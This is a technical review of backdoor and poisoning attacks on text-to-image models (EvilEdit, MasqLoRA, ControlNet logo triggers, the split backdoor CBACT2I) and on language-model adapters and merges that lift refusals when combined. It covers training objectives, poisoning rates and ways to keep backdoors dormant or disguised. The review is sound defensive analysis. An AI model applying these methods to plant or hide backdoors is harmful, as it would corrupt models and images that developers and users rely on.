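Besides affecting viewers, a backdoor can corrupt other models trained on the generated images. Wang and colleagues made a model that drew speed limit signs when the prompt asked for stop signs. If a developer trained a traffic sign recognizer on such images without checking them, the recognizer would learn the error.

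Wang and colleagues needed about 12 hours for BadT2I and one second for EvilEdit on the same hardware. The paper *STEDiff* describes the time and memory needed for fine-tuning as an obstacle to attackers, and reports that some of that effort is redundant. Attackers who edit the weights directly don't face this obstacle, so the time and memory needed for training offer defenders little protection.

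### Word embeddings

Learned words can avoid the problem of similar phrases. Huang and colleagues compared two ways to create a backdoor by training a personalization method on pictures that don't match their caption. A new-token backdoor adds an entry to the text encoder's dictionary and learns a vector for it, as textual inversion does. An existing-token backdoor trains the denoiser to respond differently to words already in the dictionary, as DreamBooth does.

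An attacker can make the new entry an ordinary two-word phrase. The text encoder then looks up the attacker's vector for the phrase instead of the vectors for the two words. Each word on its own keeps its old vector, so even if one of them is "car", a prompt that uses "car" without the other word still produces a car.

An existing-token backdoor has no such separation. The denoiser already produces cars for "car", and now it must produce, say, a particular dog for a phrase containing that word. Huang and colleagues found that the outcome varied from picture to picture. They tried two trigger phrases with five target objects each, generated 100 pictures per combination, and used CLIP to classify each picture as showing the trigger object or the target object. The new-token backdoors succeeded in 99 to 100 percent of the pictures, compared with 44 to 100 percent for the existing-token backdoors.

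The existing-token backdoors also damaged the model badly. Huang and colleagues prompted the model for seven kinds of everyday object without using the trigger. With the clean model, CLIP recognized the requested object in 94 to 100 percent of pictures. With the existing-token backdoors, the averages fell to between 6 and 43 percent, depending on the object. With the new-token backdoors, the figures were 99 percent or above.

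Anyone using a model with that much damage would notice. But the damage may be smaller on other subjects, because Huang and colleagues tested the same kinds of object they had used in their attacks. When Wang and colleagues tested a model with a DreamBooth-style backdoor on 10,000 varied captions, FID rose from 16.16 to 21.06, a visible but moderate loss of quality.

Huang and colleagues consider new-token backdoors hard to find, because the dictionary has tens of thousands of entries and the victim doesn't know which one is new. That is true when the attacker publishes a whole text encoder with an enlarged dictionary, but less true when an embedding is distributed separately, because its file contains little except the new entry. The user downloads the embedding in order to type its word, and will see at once if the word produces the wrong image.

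To hide a backdoor in such a file, an attacker would need a learned word that works as advertised by itself but behaves differently next to certain other words. *Backdooring Textual Inversion for Concept Censorship* (2023) and THEMIS (NDSS security conference, 2025) use this same mechanism to protect an embedding from misuse, for example one that depicts a real person. The publisher makes words that would signal misuse into triggers, so that combining one with the learned word produces a harmless target picture.

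A screening tool that looked for learned words with hidden conditions would flag a protected embedding along with a malicious one.

### LoRA adapters

A backdoor is harder to hide in an adapter than in a denoiser, because the adapter also has to do what its download page describes. Lyu and colleagues studied an adapter that generates a particular sports car when the prompt contains "car". Their attack, MasqLoRA, makes the same adapter generate something else, such as a cat, when a certain adjective comes before "car".

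#### Why plain poisoning fails

The obvious method is to train the adapter on a mix of sports car pictures captioned "car" and cat pictures captioned with the trigger phrase. When Lyu and colleagues tried this, the trigger produced the target in only 5.4 percent of pictures on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4.9 percent on SDXL.

Lyu and colleagues call the cause semantic conflict. The text embeddings for "car" and for the trigger phrase are very similar, so the denoiser receives nearly the same input for both, but the training examples pair them with completely different pictures. An update that improves the output for one tends to worsen it for the other. They add that a low-rank correction tends to produce smooth, broad changes, so it is badly suited to making the output differ sharply between two phrases with similar embeddings.

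A simplified calculation shows how much a single layer's adapter must amplify a small difference between inputs. For an input x, the adapter adds BAx to the layer's output. Let x₁ be the vector for "car" and x₂ the vector for the trigger phrase, both of length one. If their cosine similarity is 0.99, their difference has length √(2 − 2 · 0.99), or about 0.14. To add nothing for x₁ but a vector of length one for x₂, the adapter must map that difference to an output about seven times as long. It must learn this very specific amplification while also learning to draw the sports car.

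But low rank can't be the whole explanation, because EvilEdit distinguishes "cat" with an adjective from "cat" alone using a correction to each matrix that also has very low rank. Such a correction seems hard to find by ordinary training on pictures, especially when the same adapter has to learn another function.

#### How alignment resolves the conflict

MasqLoRA moves the decision into the text encoder. People who make adapters for Stable Diffusion commonly include corrections for the text encoder as well as the denoiser, and Lyu and colleagues use the text encoder's share to change what the trigger means. Their training adds the term

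(1 − s_p)² + (1 + s_n)²

to the usual error. Here s_p is the cosine similarity between the embedding of the trigger, as changed by the adapter, and the base model's embedding of "cat". The other number, s_n, is its similarity to the base model's embedding of "car". The term is small when the trigger's embedding points the same way as "cat" and away from "car".

When the prompt contains the trigger phrase, the denoiser receives approximately the embedding of "cat". It could already generate cats, so it no longer has to produce two different outputs from nearly the same input. *Rickrolling the Artist* uses the same mechanism, but here it is contained in an adapter that also has a legitimate use.

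Lyu and colleagues also gave the poisoned examples more weight at the noisiest steps, where the denoiser sets the overall layout of a picture. This mostly made the target pictures clearer and had a smaller effect on how often they appeared.

With both changes, the attack succeeded 99.8 percent of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 99.6 percent on SDXL, averaged over three targets (a cat, a dog and a plane) with 5,000 triggered pictures for each. On prompts without the trigger, the CLIP score on Stable Diffusion 1.5 was 31.42, compared with 32.36 for an adapter without a backdoor, so the backdoor only slightly weakened the adapter's advertised function.

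The comparison with plain poisoning doesn't control for adapter size. The plainly poisoned adapter for Stable Diffusion 1.5 had about 15 million parameters and the MasqLoRA adapter about 28 million, so MasqLoRA's greater capacity could partly explain its higher success rate. But when Lyu and colleagues removed the alignment term from MasqLoRA, the success rate fell to a low level again, which suggests that alignment explains most of the difference.

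When Lyu and colleagues gave the alignment term too much weight, prompts for an ordinary car began to produce cats. An attacker therefore has to choose between a more reliable trigger and a better disguise. Lyu and colleagues also propose an audit that looks for the sudden change in the trigger's meaning, which can reveal the backdoor to defenders.

#### How far to trust the numbers

Another AI model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, classified each picture as showing the target or not. Relying on a model for this is unlikely to affect the results much for objects, since a capable model can tell a cat from a car. A separate measure based on CLIP gave consistent results. It divides a picture's similarity to the target by its similarity to the original subject, so a value above one means the picture is more similar to the target. The value was 1.43 for MasqLoRA and 0.71 for plain poisoning.

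In the other scenario, an adapter for an artistic style produces prohibited content when the prompt also contains a common phrase about picture quality. Lyu and colleagues tried six styles with six categories of content, and success rates ranged from 75.1 to 88.1 percent. Success is harder to judge here because it is often debatable whether a picture belongs to a prohibited category, so a different judge might arrive at different rates.

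The object tests also used a single short sentence as the prompt, changing only whether it included the adjective. People who use adapters often write much longer prompts, in which other words might weaken the trigger. Neither scenario involved FLUX, the most common model family in the collection of adapters by Africa and colleagues.

#### Stacking several adapters

Because users often load several adapters at once, Lyu and colleagues loaded up to four of theirs together on Stable Diffusion 1.5:

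| Number of backdoored adapters | Success, objects | CLIP score, objects | Success, styles | CLIP score, styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 31.22 | 81.4% | 30.6 |
| 2 | 96.8% | 31.1 | 77.2% | 27.3 |
| 3 | 94.5% | 30.8 | 68.7% | 25.9 |
| 4 | 91.6% | 27.3 | 65.5% | 23.4 |

The object backdoors still worked well. The style backdoors lost about a fifth of their success rate, probably because each style affects the whole picture and the adapters interfere with one another. CLIP scores on prompts without a trigger also fell. Images made with four style adapters together matched the prompt noticeably worse than images made with one, and a user might remove some of the adapters for that reason alone.

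Every adapter in these stacks had a backdoor, but a typical victim would have one backdoored adapter among several harmless ones. The table doesn't show how well the backdoor would work in that case. Chen and colleagues came closer to testing it when they merged poisoned adapters with harmless ones, and the backdoors survived. But they used a different attack, so their result may not carry over to MasqLoRA.

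### ControlNets

A ControlNet can carry a backdoor without any change to the base model. In *Losing Control*, Lapid and Dubin (2025) put the trigger in the picture that the user supplies to guide the layout, so the prompt needs no trigger words. When a small logo appears in one corner of that picture, the model produces a prohibited image that the attacker chose in advance, regardless of the prompt.

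The attacker poisons the training data by adding the logo to some of the pictures, extracting an edge map from each in the usual way, and pairing those maps with the prohibited image. The ControlNet learns from these and from clean pairs with the ordinary training objective, so a developer who trained on a contaminated collection could build the backdoor without knowing it. Publishing a malicious ControlNet is easier, because the publisher controls the training as well as the data. Lapid and Dubin counted more than 1,100 ControlNets on Hugging Face and note that anyone can upload one with little or no verification.

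They trained on 1,000 pictures at a time, either of varied objects from the ImageNet collection or of celebrities' faces, and poisoned 1, 5 or 10 percent of them:

| Training pictures and base model | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 91% | 100% | 89% |
| Objects, Stable Diffusion 2 | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Faces, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 64% | 96% | 96% |
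| Faces, Stable Diffusion 2 | 98% | 74% | 92% |

Ten poisoned pictures in a thousand were enough for a success rate of at least 90 percent in three of the four settings. A generated picture counted as a success only if a classifier for prohibited content scored it above 0.7 and it resembled the attacker's chosen image.

Higher poisoning rates didn't reliably make the attack more successful. On faces with Stable Diffusion 2, the success rate fell from 98 to 74 percent and then rose to 92 percent as the poisoning rate increased. Testing on only 100 pictures per figure doesn't explain the drop, since a measured rate of 74 percent is compatible with a true rate of roughly 65 to 83 percent. Variation between training runs is a more likely cause. The table gives one figure per setting, so it doesn't show how large that variation is, and the ranking of the three poisoning rates by success within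 a row means little.

The user has some control over this backdoor, because ControlNet software has a weight that sets how strongly the control picture affects the result. Below a weight of 0.4, the content classifier's scores were close to zero in all four settings. Above 0.5 they rose steeply, and by 0.7 the backdoor was at full strength in every setting except faces on Stable Diffusion 2, where the average score never went much above 0.65. A low weight is not much of a defence, however, because it also weakens the control over layout that people use a ControlNet to get.

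At low strength, the logo was almost invisible in the photograph but still clear in the edge map that the ControlNet receives. A person who looks at the edge map might therefore catch a trigger they would miss in the photograph.

Lapid and Dubin also report that when the control image lacks the logo, the poisoned ControlNet's pictures are indistinguishable from those of an unpoisoned one. Their table of image quality doesn't show whether this is true, because it covers ControlNets with 1, 5 and 10 percent poison but none without any.

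An attacker could get the logo into a victim's control picture by sharing ready-made edge maps or pose drawings that contain it. On a website that lets customers upload control pictures, the attacker could upload one containing the logo, and the victim would be the company that runs the site.

### Why the same attack gets different scores

Wang and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues both repeated earlier attacks using the code their inventors had published. Their results can be compared with the original ones:

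| Attack | Success reported by its inventors | Success measured by Wang and colleagues | Success measured by Lyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, object version | 65.8–73.0% | 47.5% | 75.2% |
| DreamBooth-style backdoor | 44–100% | 69.8% | 82.5% |
| EvilEdit | 100% | 100% (their own attack, same test) | 98.3% |

The scores for BadT2I differ by almost 28 points between the two later papers, which used different triggers, targets and judges. Wang and colleagues used a standard image classifier as the judge, and Lyu and colleagues used Gemini. A difference of 10 or 20 points between attacks tested in separate papers is therefore weak evidence that one works better than the other. Comparisons within a paper are more informative, and in both papers EvilEdit did best, the DreamBooth-style backdoor came next and BadT2I did worst.

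The choice of prompts probably affects these rates too. The tests that produced rates near 100 percent for EvilEdit, the new-token backdoors and MasqLoRA's object backdoors all used one short sentence with little besides the trigger. Zhai and colleagues drew their prompts from a collection of varied captions, which are closer to what people type, and their object and style backdoors never got above 76 percent.

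## Can a backdoor be divided between two components?

Jiang and colleagues divided a backdoor between a text encoder and a denoiser. They call the attack CBACT2I, for Combinational Backdoor Attack against Customized T2I (text-to-image) models, and first published it in 2024, revising the paper in 2025. The target appears only when a user combines both altered components and the prompt contains the trigger. If only one altered component is present, the trigger is supposed to have no effect, a property called dormancy. A person who tests either component with an unaltered counterpart should therefore see ordinary pictures, even if they guess the trigger.

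### How the two halves work together

When a prompt contains the trigger, the altered text encoder produces the text embeddings that a clean encoder would produce for the prompt without the trigger, except that it replaces one vector with a fixed vector chosen by the attacker. I'll call this fixed vector the mark. The altered denoiser generates the target when it receives the mark and otherwise behaves normally. The mark doesn't need to mean anything, because the attacker trained both components to use it.

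To make the altered text encoder Ẽ, the attacker starts from a clean encoder E and reduces

L_encoder = α · D(Ẽ(y*), m(E(y))) + (1 − α) · D(Ẽ(y), E(y))

Here y is an ordinary prompt, y* is the same prompt with the trigger, m overwrites one vector with the mark, and D is the distance between two sets of embeddings. The first term makes triggered prompts produce the mark. The second keeps ordinary prompts' embeddings close to the clean encoder's, as in *Rickrolling the Artist*. α sets the balance between the two terms.

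The attacker trains the altered denoiser ε̃ to reduce the average of

L_denoiser = β · ‖ε̃(z*, t, m(E(y))) − n‖² + (1 − β) · ‖ε̃(z, t, E(y)) − ε(z, t, E(y))‖²

The first term is the usual noise-prediction error, computed on a target picture paired with marked embeddings. Here z* is the noisy target picture, n is the noise in it, and t is the step. The second term compares the altered denoiser with the clean one, ε, on an ordinary noisy picture z with unmarked embeddings. As before, β sets the balance between the two terms.

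The second formula doesn't include the altered encoder. The attacker trains the denoiser with a clean encoder and writes the mark directly into the embeddings, so the two components can be trained in parallel. Training them this way took Jiang and colleagues 63 minutes, compared with 51 minutes for a backdoor in the denoiser alone and 176 minutes for training both networks together.

Unlike in *Rickrolling the Artist*, the embeddings of a triggered prompt still describe what the user asked for, so a clean denoiser would generate the requested image. The altered denoiser can produce an exact picture, which a text encoder can't do by itself.

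The training objectives explain well why the backdoor stays dormant in one of the two mixed pairings, an altered denoiser with a clean text encoder. The clean encoder never learned to produce the mark, so it sends the denoiser only ordinary embeddings. The second term of the denoiser's objective trains it to treat those as a clean denoiser would.

The two objectives don't guarantee that the backdoor stays dormant when the encoder is altered and the denoiser is clean, because neither includes a term for this case. The trigger still produces the mark, which then reaches a denoiser that wasn't trained on it. The attacker has to hope that the mark has little effect on a clean denoiser, and only a test can show whether that is true.

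### What the tests found

Jiang and colleagues compared all four pairings on Stable Diffusion 1.4. These are their results when the target was a fixed cartoon image:

| Text encoder | Denoiser | FID on ordinary prompts | Similarity to the target on triggered prompts (SSIM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 17.12 | No figure |
| Altered | Clean | 17.44 | No figure |
| Clean | Altered | 17.51 | 0.11 |
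| Altered | Altered | 17.69–17.77 | 0.94–0.95 |

The full pair reproduced the cartoon almost exactly, with an SSIM of 0.94 to 0.95. With a clean encoder, the altered denoiser produced pictures that barely resembled the cartoon. When the target was a Van Gogh style, the full pair succeeded on about 94 percent of triggered prompts. Image quality on ordinary prompts hardly differed between the four pairings.

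Only a few sample pictures support the claim that the backdoor stays dormant when the altered encoder is paired with a clean denoiser. In a footnote in the 2024 version of the paper, Jiang and colleagues say that this pairing leads to the same conclusions, but they give no numbers.

If the trigger made pictures worse or strange even with a clean denoiser, a person testing the encoder alone could notice that something was wrong without ever seeing the target. The FID of 17.44 doesn't show whether this happens, because it comes from ordinary prompts. A success rate for the cartoon wouldn't help much either, because a clean denoiser has never learned that cartoon and would almost certainly not produce it.

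The earlier version includes a useful result that the revision omits. When Jiang and colleagues combined a clean encoder with an altered denoiser, their style classifier found the Van Gogh style in 4.9 to 8.6 percent of pictures from triggered prompts. Some of these detections were probably mistakes. Jiang and colleagues don't report how often the classifier found the style in pictures from a completely clean model, so it isn't clear whether the altered denoiser produced any of the style on its own.

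Jiang and colleagues also tested the attack on the practical targets they consider most worrying, generating 100 pictures for each and asking OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge them. The attack succeeded in 97 percent of pictures for racial bias, 98 percent for violent content and 94 percent for a car company's logo. The bias result is hard to interpret because GPT-4o had to say whether the doctor in the picture was white, and they do not report how often the clean model drew a white doctor. If it did so in 60 percent of pictures, the backdoor would have raised that share by only 37 percentage points.

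#### Different encoders and denoisers

Jiang and colleagues paired three encoders with three denoisers and scored the nine combinations for image quality. All nine also reproduced the cartoon, with SSIM between 0.93 and 0.96. The encoders were OpenAI's original, one from a model trained on pictures from the commercial generator Midjourney, and one adapted to anime prompts with LoRA. The denoisers were Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Waifu Diffusion 1.4.

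This experiment shows that an attacker can use the same mark in several encoders and several denoisers, and that any of the encoders will then work with any of the denoisers. One pair could also hold up to ten backdoors with only slightly lower attack success and image quality. The experiment doesn't test dormancy, because every combination paired an altered encoder with an altered denoiser.

These components all belong to the first generation of Stable Diffusion, which has one text encoder. *Tuning Just Enough* (2026) studies backdoors in Stable Diffusion 3 and points out that earlier work on text encoders mainly used outdated models. Stable Diffusion 3 has several text encoders, so a mark from one would be only part of what the denoiser receives. CBACT2I's results don't show whether that would be enough to activate the backdoor.

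No one appears to have published an independent replication of CBACT2I. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) tests its detector on five attacks, including BadT2I, EvilEdit, MasqLoRA and *Rickrolling the Artist*, but not on CBACT2I.

### Where is the mark?

Jiang and colleagues say they put the mark in "the first vector of the text embeddings". This is puzzling, because the first vector from Stable Diffusion's text encoder can't depend on the prompt.

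The encoder turns every prompt into 77 vectors. The first belongs to a start token that comes before every prompt, and the rest belong, in order, to the prompt's own tokens, an end token and padding (Kim and No, 2026, *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*). The encoder is causally masked, which means that each vector can depend only on its own token and the tokens before it (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2024, *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*; *STEDiff*). Nothing comes before the start token, so its vector is the same for every prompt. Retraining the encoder can change that vector, but can't make it respond to a trigger in the prompt.

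The paper's appendix repeats the phrase "first vector" without naming the token, so the rest of this argument is an inference from how the encoder works. Jiang and colleagues do not report it.

Suppose "first vector" means the start token's vector. The encoder's objective then asks for the mark when the trigger is present and the clean start vector when it is absent, although the encoder can produce only one vector for both cases. If D is the squared distance, which is what Jiang and colleagues used, the best compromise is

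α · mark + (1 − α) · clean start vector

The altered encoder would produce this mixture for every prompt, so a denoiser that responded only to the mark would react to every prompt or to none. However, the reported backdoor reacts only to triggered prompts.

"First vector" might instead mean the vector of the prompt's first word. That vector depends only on the start token and the first word, so the attack would work only if that word contained the trigger. In the paper's illustration, the trigger is in the ninth word.

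The mark is therefore probably in the trigger's own vector or a later one, unless the experiments used an encoder without the usual mask. The training code or an independent replication could settle this.

The mark's position also affects how plausible it is that the backdoor stays dormant when only the encoder is altered. Yu and colleagues found that removing any single vector except the start token's left the overall content of Stable Diffusion's pictures intact. A mark in one of the later vectors might therefore have little effect on a clean denoiser. This is only weak support, because removing a vector isn't the same as replacing it with an unusual one.

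Researchers also disagree about which of the later vectors matter most. Kim and No kept the start, end and padding vectors, set the prompt's own vectors to zero, and still got pictures similar to the originals. Yu and colleagues found that the prompt's vectors mattered more and that blocking the same number of padding vectors had a negligible effect. The choice of prompts may explain part of the disagreement, since Kim and No's main tests used prompts for which the model reproduces a picture from its training data. For now, a defender can't assume that an effective mark would be in any particular place.

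Jiang and colleagues present the small change as an advantage for the attacker. The embeddings of clean and triggered prompts had a similarity of 0.93, compared with 0.26 for *Rickrolling the Artist*. However, a single score for all 77 vectors can hide one very unusual vector, so a check on the encoder's output to the denoiser would work better if it examined each vector separately.

The altered encoder produces the mark whenever it receives the trigger, with any denoiser. Inspecting the embeddings may therefore expose the backdoor even while it is dormant and the generated images look normal. Once both altered components are in the same model, the backdoor is no longer dormant, and detectors that monitor the running model did about as well against CBACT2I as against *Rickrolling the Artist* when the attacks had comparable targets.

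### How many people would end up with both halves?

Dividing a backdoor makes it much less likely to reach any particular user. Suppose a million people build image generators, 1 percent of them use the altered text encoder, and 2 percent use the altered denoiser. If they choose the two independently, the number who have both is

1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 200

A complete backdoor in the encoder would have reached 10,000 people, and one in the denoiser would have reached 20,000. Users must also type the trigger to see the target, so far fewer than 200 people might ever see it.

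For the same reason, few people can discover the backdoor. Of the 10,000 people who use the encoder, 9,800 have a different denoiser and should see nothing suspicious even if they type the trigger. If one of the other 200 reports a problem with the encoder, most people who try to reproduce it will fail, and they may reasonably conclude that the encoder is fine and the report was mistaken.

People don't choose components independently, though. In Jiang and colleagues' commercial scenario, the developer wants a model that understands anime vocabulary and draws in the style of Midjourney. The attacker can alter an encoder that understands the vocabulary and a denoiser that draws in that style. If many people want both, more than 2 percent of the encoder's users will also have the denoiser.

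An attacker can also encourage people to use the components together. *Colluding LoRA* (Ding, 2026), a paper about language models, suggests that an attacker could present malicious adapters as a matching set or use their download pages to recommend combining them. If 30 percent of the encoder's 10,000 users followed such advice, 3,000 people would have the complete backdoor. The maximum is 10,000, because the complete backdoor requires the encoder.

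An attacker can also reach more people by publishing more files. If the attacker released five encoders and five denoisers with the same mark, each as popular as its counterpart in the first example, about 5 percent of people would use one of the encoders and 10 percent one of the denoisers. If people chose the two independently, 5,000 would have a working pair. But the attacker would have to make ten useful components instead of two, and a defender who recognized the mark in one could look for it in the others.

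An attacker who encourages people to combine the components gives up some secrecy, because a reviewer who reads the recommendation can test the pair. If the attacker instead uploads both halves as one ready-made model, every user and every reviewer gets the complete backdoor, so dividing it has little advantage over putting all of it in the denoiser.

A low number of users matters less to an attacker with a specific victim in mind. Jiang and colleagues say that CBACT2I allows an attacker to target particular developers. If a company has revealed which kinds of encoder and denoiser it uses, an attacker could make attractive versions of both and wait for that company to adopt them.

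They also mention a harmless use, hiding a private picture in the pair so that only someone with both components and the trigger can recover it. They don't claim this is better than existing ways of hiding pictures.

### Similar attacks on language models

A backdoor can require several triggers and still be contained in a single component. *LoRA-Patch* (2026), a paper on defending language models, tests a backdoor that activates only when three triggers appear in the same instruction, but the whole backdoor is in one adapter. Its attacker needs users to type an unusual combination of triggers, while an attacker using CBACT2I needs them to download a combination of components.

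Ding divided harmful behaviour between two LoRA adapters for language models, one that imitates Shakespeare's style and one that helps with mathematics. With either adapter alone, the model refuses dangerous requests about as often as it did before, but it answers them when both are loaded. The combination of adapters serves as the trigger, and the prompt contains none.

Ding's training covers every combination of the two adapters a user might load. Each step trains the first adapter alone to be useful and refuse harmful requests, does the same for the second, and then trains both together to comply with harmful requests. CBACT2I has no similar objective for an altered encoder paired with a clean denoiser.

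The models gave harmful answers far more often with both adapters than with either one alone. On requests from the collection Ding had used in training, one safety classifier labelled none of the three models' answers harmful with either adapter alone, but 98 to 100 percent with both. A second classifier labelled 80 to 91 percent harmful with both. On a different, harder collection, the second classifier labelled 48 to 69 percent harmful with both adapters and 1 to 11 percent with one.

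Ding also used an honest programming adapter to check whether combining any two adapters would have the same effect. On the harder collection, this adapter led to harmful answers 16.0 percent of the time on its own, 16.4 percent with the Shakespeare adapter, and 4.3 percent with the mathematics adapter. The intended pair led to harmful answers 60.5 percent of the time. The harm therefore came from that particular pair, not from merging in general. CBACT2I would benefit from an equally clear control for its untested pairing.

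Using more than two adapters brought little benefit. The share of harmful answers rose from 60.5 percent with two adapters to 65.4 percent with three, and was 65.1 percent with four. Each extra adapter also makes it less likely that anyone will assemble the full set. In the example of a million builders, requiring a third component that 1 percent of people use would reduce the number of victims from 200 to two.

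#### Attacks that depend on merging weights

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, divided an attack between two complete language models. People often merge models by averaging their weights. The attacker first finds a change W that would make the merged model unsafe when subtracted from its weights. They then subtract D₁ from one model and D₂ from the other, where

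D₁ + D₂ = 2W

Averaging the models subtracts exactly W. The two changes can be written as D₁ = W + R and D₂ = W − R, where R is a disguise that changes how each model behaves alone and cancels out in the average. If a user gives the first model a share x of the merge and the second 1 − x, the merged model instead loses

W + (2x − 1)R

The disguise cancels completely only when x is one half, which fits the results. With one pair of models, 84.8 percent of the merged model's answers to harmful requests were harmful when x was 0.6, compared with 46.9 percent when x was 0.9.

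When three pairs of altered models were merged, the results gave harmful answers 71.9 to 85.4 percent of the time, compared with 1.9 to 24.0 percent for merges of the unaltered models. The conditions favoured the attacker because, wherever Li and colleagues don't state the merge settings, they chose the ones that produced the most harmful answers.

Li and colleagues describe the separate models as about as safe as the originals, but in three of the six, the rate of harmful answers rose by more than 20 percentage points, in one case from 1.0 to 23.3 percent. The altered models also lost between 5 and 16 points on a test of general knowledge. Someone who compared them with the originals would have had good reason to be suspicious, whereas Ding's adapters were much better disguised.

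The attacks by Ding and by Li and colleagues are not close equivalents of CBACT2I, because neither needs a trigger. Ding cites MergeBackdoor, a 2025 attack on merged models, as an attack that requires a trigger in the input and divides the backdoor between components that seem harmless alone.

#### Could two image adapters do the same?

Ding and Li and colleagues tested only language models, so their results don't show that the same attacks would work on image generators. The arithmetic would be the same, since loading two LoRA adapters adds both corrections to the base weights in either kind of model. People who make images also routinely combine adapters, so an attacker wouldn't have to persuade them to do anything unusual.

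The settings people use could still weaken a divided backdoor. Users often adjust the strength of each adapter by hand, and the attack by Li and colleagues became much weaker when the two shares were very unequal. Ding's analysis suggests, though, that small changes in strength wouldn't stop the colluding adapters from working. Other adapters in the same model might also interfere, as apparently happened when Lyu and colleagues stacked their backdoored style adapters.

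A backdoor divided between two image adapters would also be harder to inspect than CBACT2I. In CBACT2I, one component sends a signal to the other through text embeddings, which a defender can examine. Two adapters that change the same weights don't need to exchange a signal, so a defender would have to examine their combined effect.

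## Can a backdoor survive customization, or wait for it?

People who download a base model often train it further on their own pictures. This training can weaken or erase a working backdoor, or it can activate a dormant one. Researchers have run a few tests of whether backdoors in image generators survive this training. The evidence for backdoors that stay dormant until customization comes almost entirely from language models and image classifiers.

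### Does a backdoor in the base model survive?

A backdoor seems to survive customization unless its trigger appears in the captions the user trains on. Zhai and colleagues put their patch backdoor into a denoiser and trained it for another 10,000 steps on ordinary captioned pictures, after which the trigger still produced the patch. The mean squared error between the generated patch and the attacker's original was only 0.068, where zero would be a perfect copy. But the backdoor soon disappeared when they put the trigger at the start of some captions, where the attack had placed it, and faded gradually when they put it at random positions.

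This makes sense, because training corrects a model's errors on the examples it receives, and if none of them contains the trigger, nothing directly corrects the model's response to it. The test was also fairly easy to survive, since the later pictures came from the same collection that Zhai and colleagues had used to implant the backdoor. They tested only the patch, so the object and style versions might be less durable.

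A DreamBooth test in *PersGuard* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this result, but its training captions contained the trigger. Liu and colleagues adapted three attacks, BadT2I, EvilEdit and the personalization backdoor by Huang and colleagues, so that the trigger was the identifier, the rare word that a DreamBooth user puts in every caption. They then gave the backdoored models just 50 steps of DreamBooth training and concluded that this effectively erased the backdoors. This training paired the trigger with pictures of the user's real subject, much as in the test where Zhai and colleagues' backdoor disappeared.

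If an attacker chooses an ordinary phrase as the trigger, a user's captions for photographs of their dog are unlikely to contain it, so fifty steps of DreamBooth might leave the backdoor almost unchanged.

Customization made the BadT2I object backdoor unreliable but did not erase its effect on the pictures. Liu and colleagues measured likeness with DINO, an image-recognition network that gives identical pictures a score of 1. After customization, the pictures produced by the backdoor scored 0.66 for likeness to the user's subject and 0.62 for likeness to the attacker's target, compared with 0.84 and 0.21 for a clean model.

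*Awakening the Hydra* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA. Its attack, Hydra, puts many backdoors into one model, and each backdoor replaces one kind of object with another. Both kinds of training gradually reduced the attack success rate, but LoRA reduced it less. Because LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, the backdoors return at full strength if the user unloads the adapter.

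The Hydra backdoors also kept working after five other methods were used to add backdoors to the same model. Their success rate, as judged by people, was 89.2 percent, compared with 98.8 percent when Hydra was used alone. Several older attacks, including EvilEdit and *Rickrolling the Artist*, often lost much more of their effect when other attacks followed. A model modified by several strangers may therefore still contain the first one's backdoor.

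Research on watermarks offers more evidence, because some model owners prove ownership with a secret trigger that makes the model produce a known picture, which is technically a backdoor. *A Recipe for Watermarking Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that such a picture still appeared after DreamBooth training, though in an altered form. *RoMa* (Xie, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes existing watermarks as often vulnerable to fine-tuning.

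*SleeperMark* (2025), a paper on more durable watermarks, suggests a reason. If a model learns the trigger as it would any new subject, it has to store the trigger alongside whatever the user teaches it later, and the two interfere. The paper hypothesizes that a trigger would last longer if its effect didn't depend on what the picture shows. That would fit the durability of Zhai and colleagues' patch, which appears in the same corner whatever the prompt describes.

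None of these experiments tests the simplest form of customization, in which a user loads another person's clean adapter onto a backdoored base model. Many backdoors would probably survive this. If the adapter changes only the denoiser, a backdoored text encoder keeps the same weights and still replaces the user's prompt. Textual inversion changes no weights, so it would also leave the backdoor in place.

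### PersGuard: a backdoor that protects certain photographs

PersGuard, a method from Liu and colleagues, is meant to make a backdoor survive some kinds of customization and not others. In their scenario, a company that publishes a base model is asked to protect someone's face or a copyrighted design, and alters the model before release. If a user then trains the model on the protected photographs, one version of PersGuard adds a warning symbol to the generated picture, another leaves out the subject, and a third replaces it, for example with Superman. If the user trains on other photographs, the model should work normally.

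The publisher trains the base model with three objectives:

- Prompts that contain the identifier should produce the protective output.
- Prompts without the identifier should produce what a clean model would produce.
- The model should already fit the protected photographs, using the captions and error measure that a DreamBooth user would use.

The last objective makes the backdoor survive. Training changes the weights in response to errors, and a model that already fits the protected photographs makes few errors on them. Customizing the model on those photographs therefore changes the weights little, and the backdoor remains. Other photographs cause larger errors and larger changes, which overwrite it. When Liu and colleagues left this objective out, customization removed the protection.

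PersGuard's first objective trains the base model itself to respond to the identifier, so typing the right identifier and class name into the downloaded model should produce the protective output even before customization. The user's photographs determine only whether the backdoor survives customization.

The version that replaces the subject worked well against methods that change the model's weights. These are the DINO scores for likeness to the subject in the user's photographs:

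| Customization method | Protected subject, clean model | Protected subject, PersGuard | Other subject, clean model | Other subject, PersGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamBooth | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| DreamBooth with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| DreamBooth on SDXL | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Textual inversion | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

Textual inversion bypassed most of the protection, because the user's search can find a word vector that produces the protected subject without triggering the backdoor.

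The version with the warning symbol was less selective, so an innocent user customizing the model on a different dog would also have received poor pictures. For an unprotected subject of the same class, likeness fell from 0.74 with a clean model to 0.54, about the same as for the protected subject.

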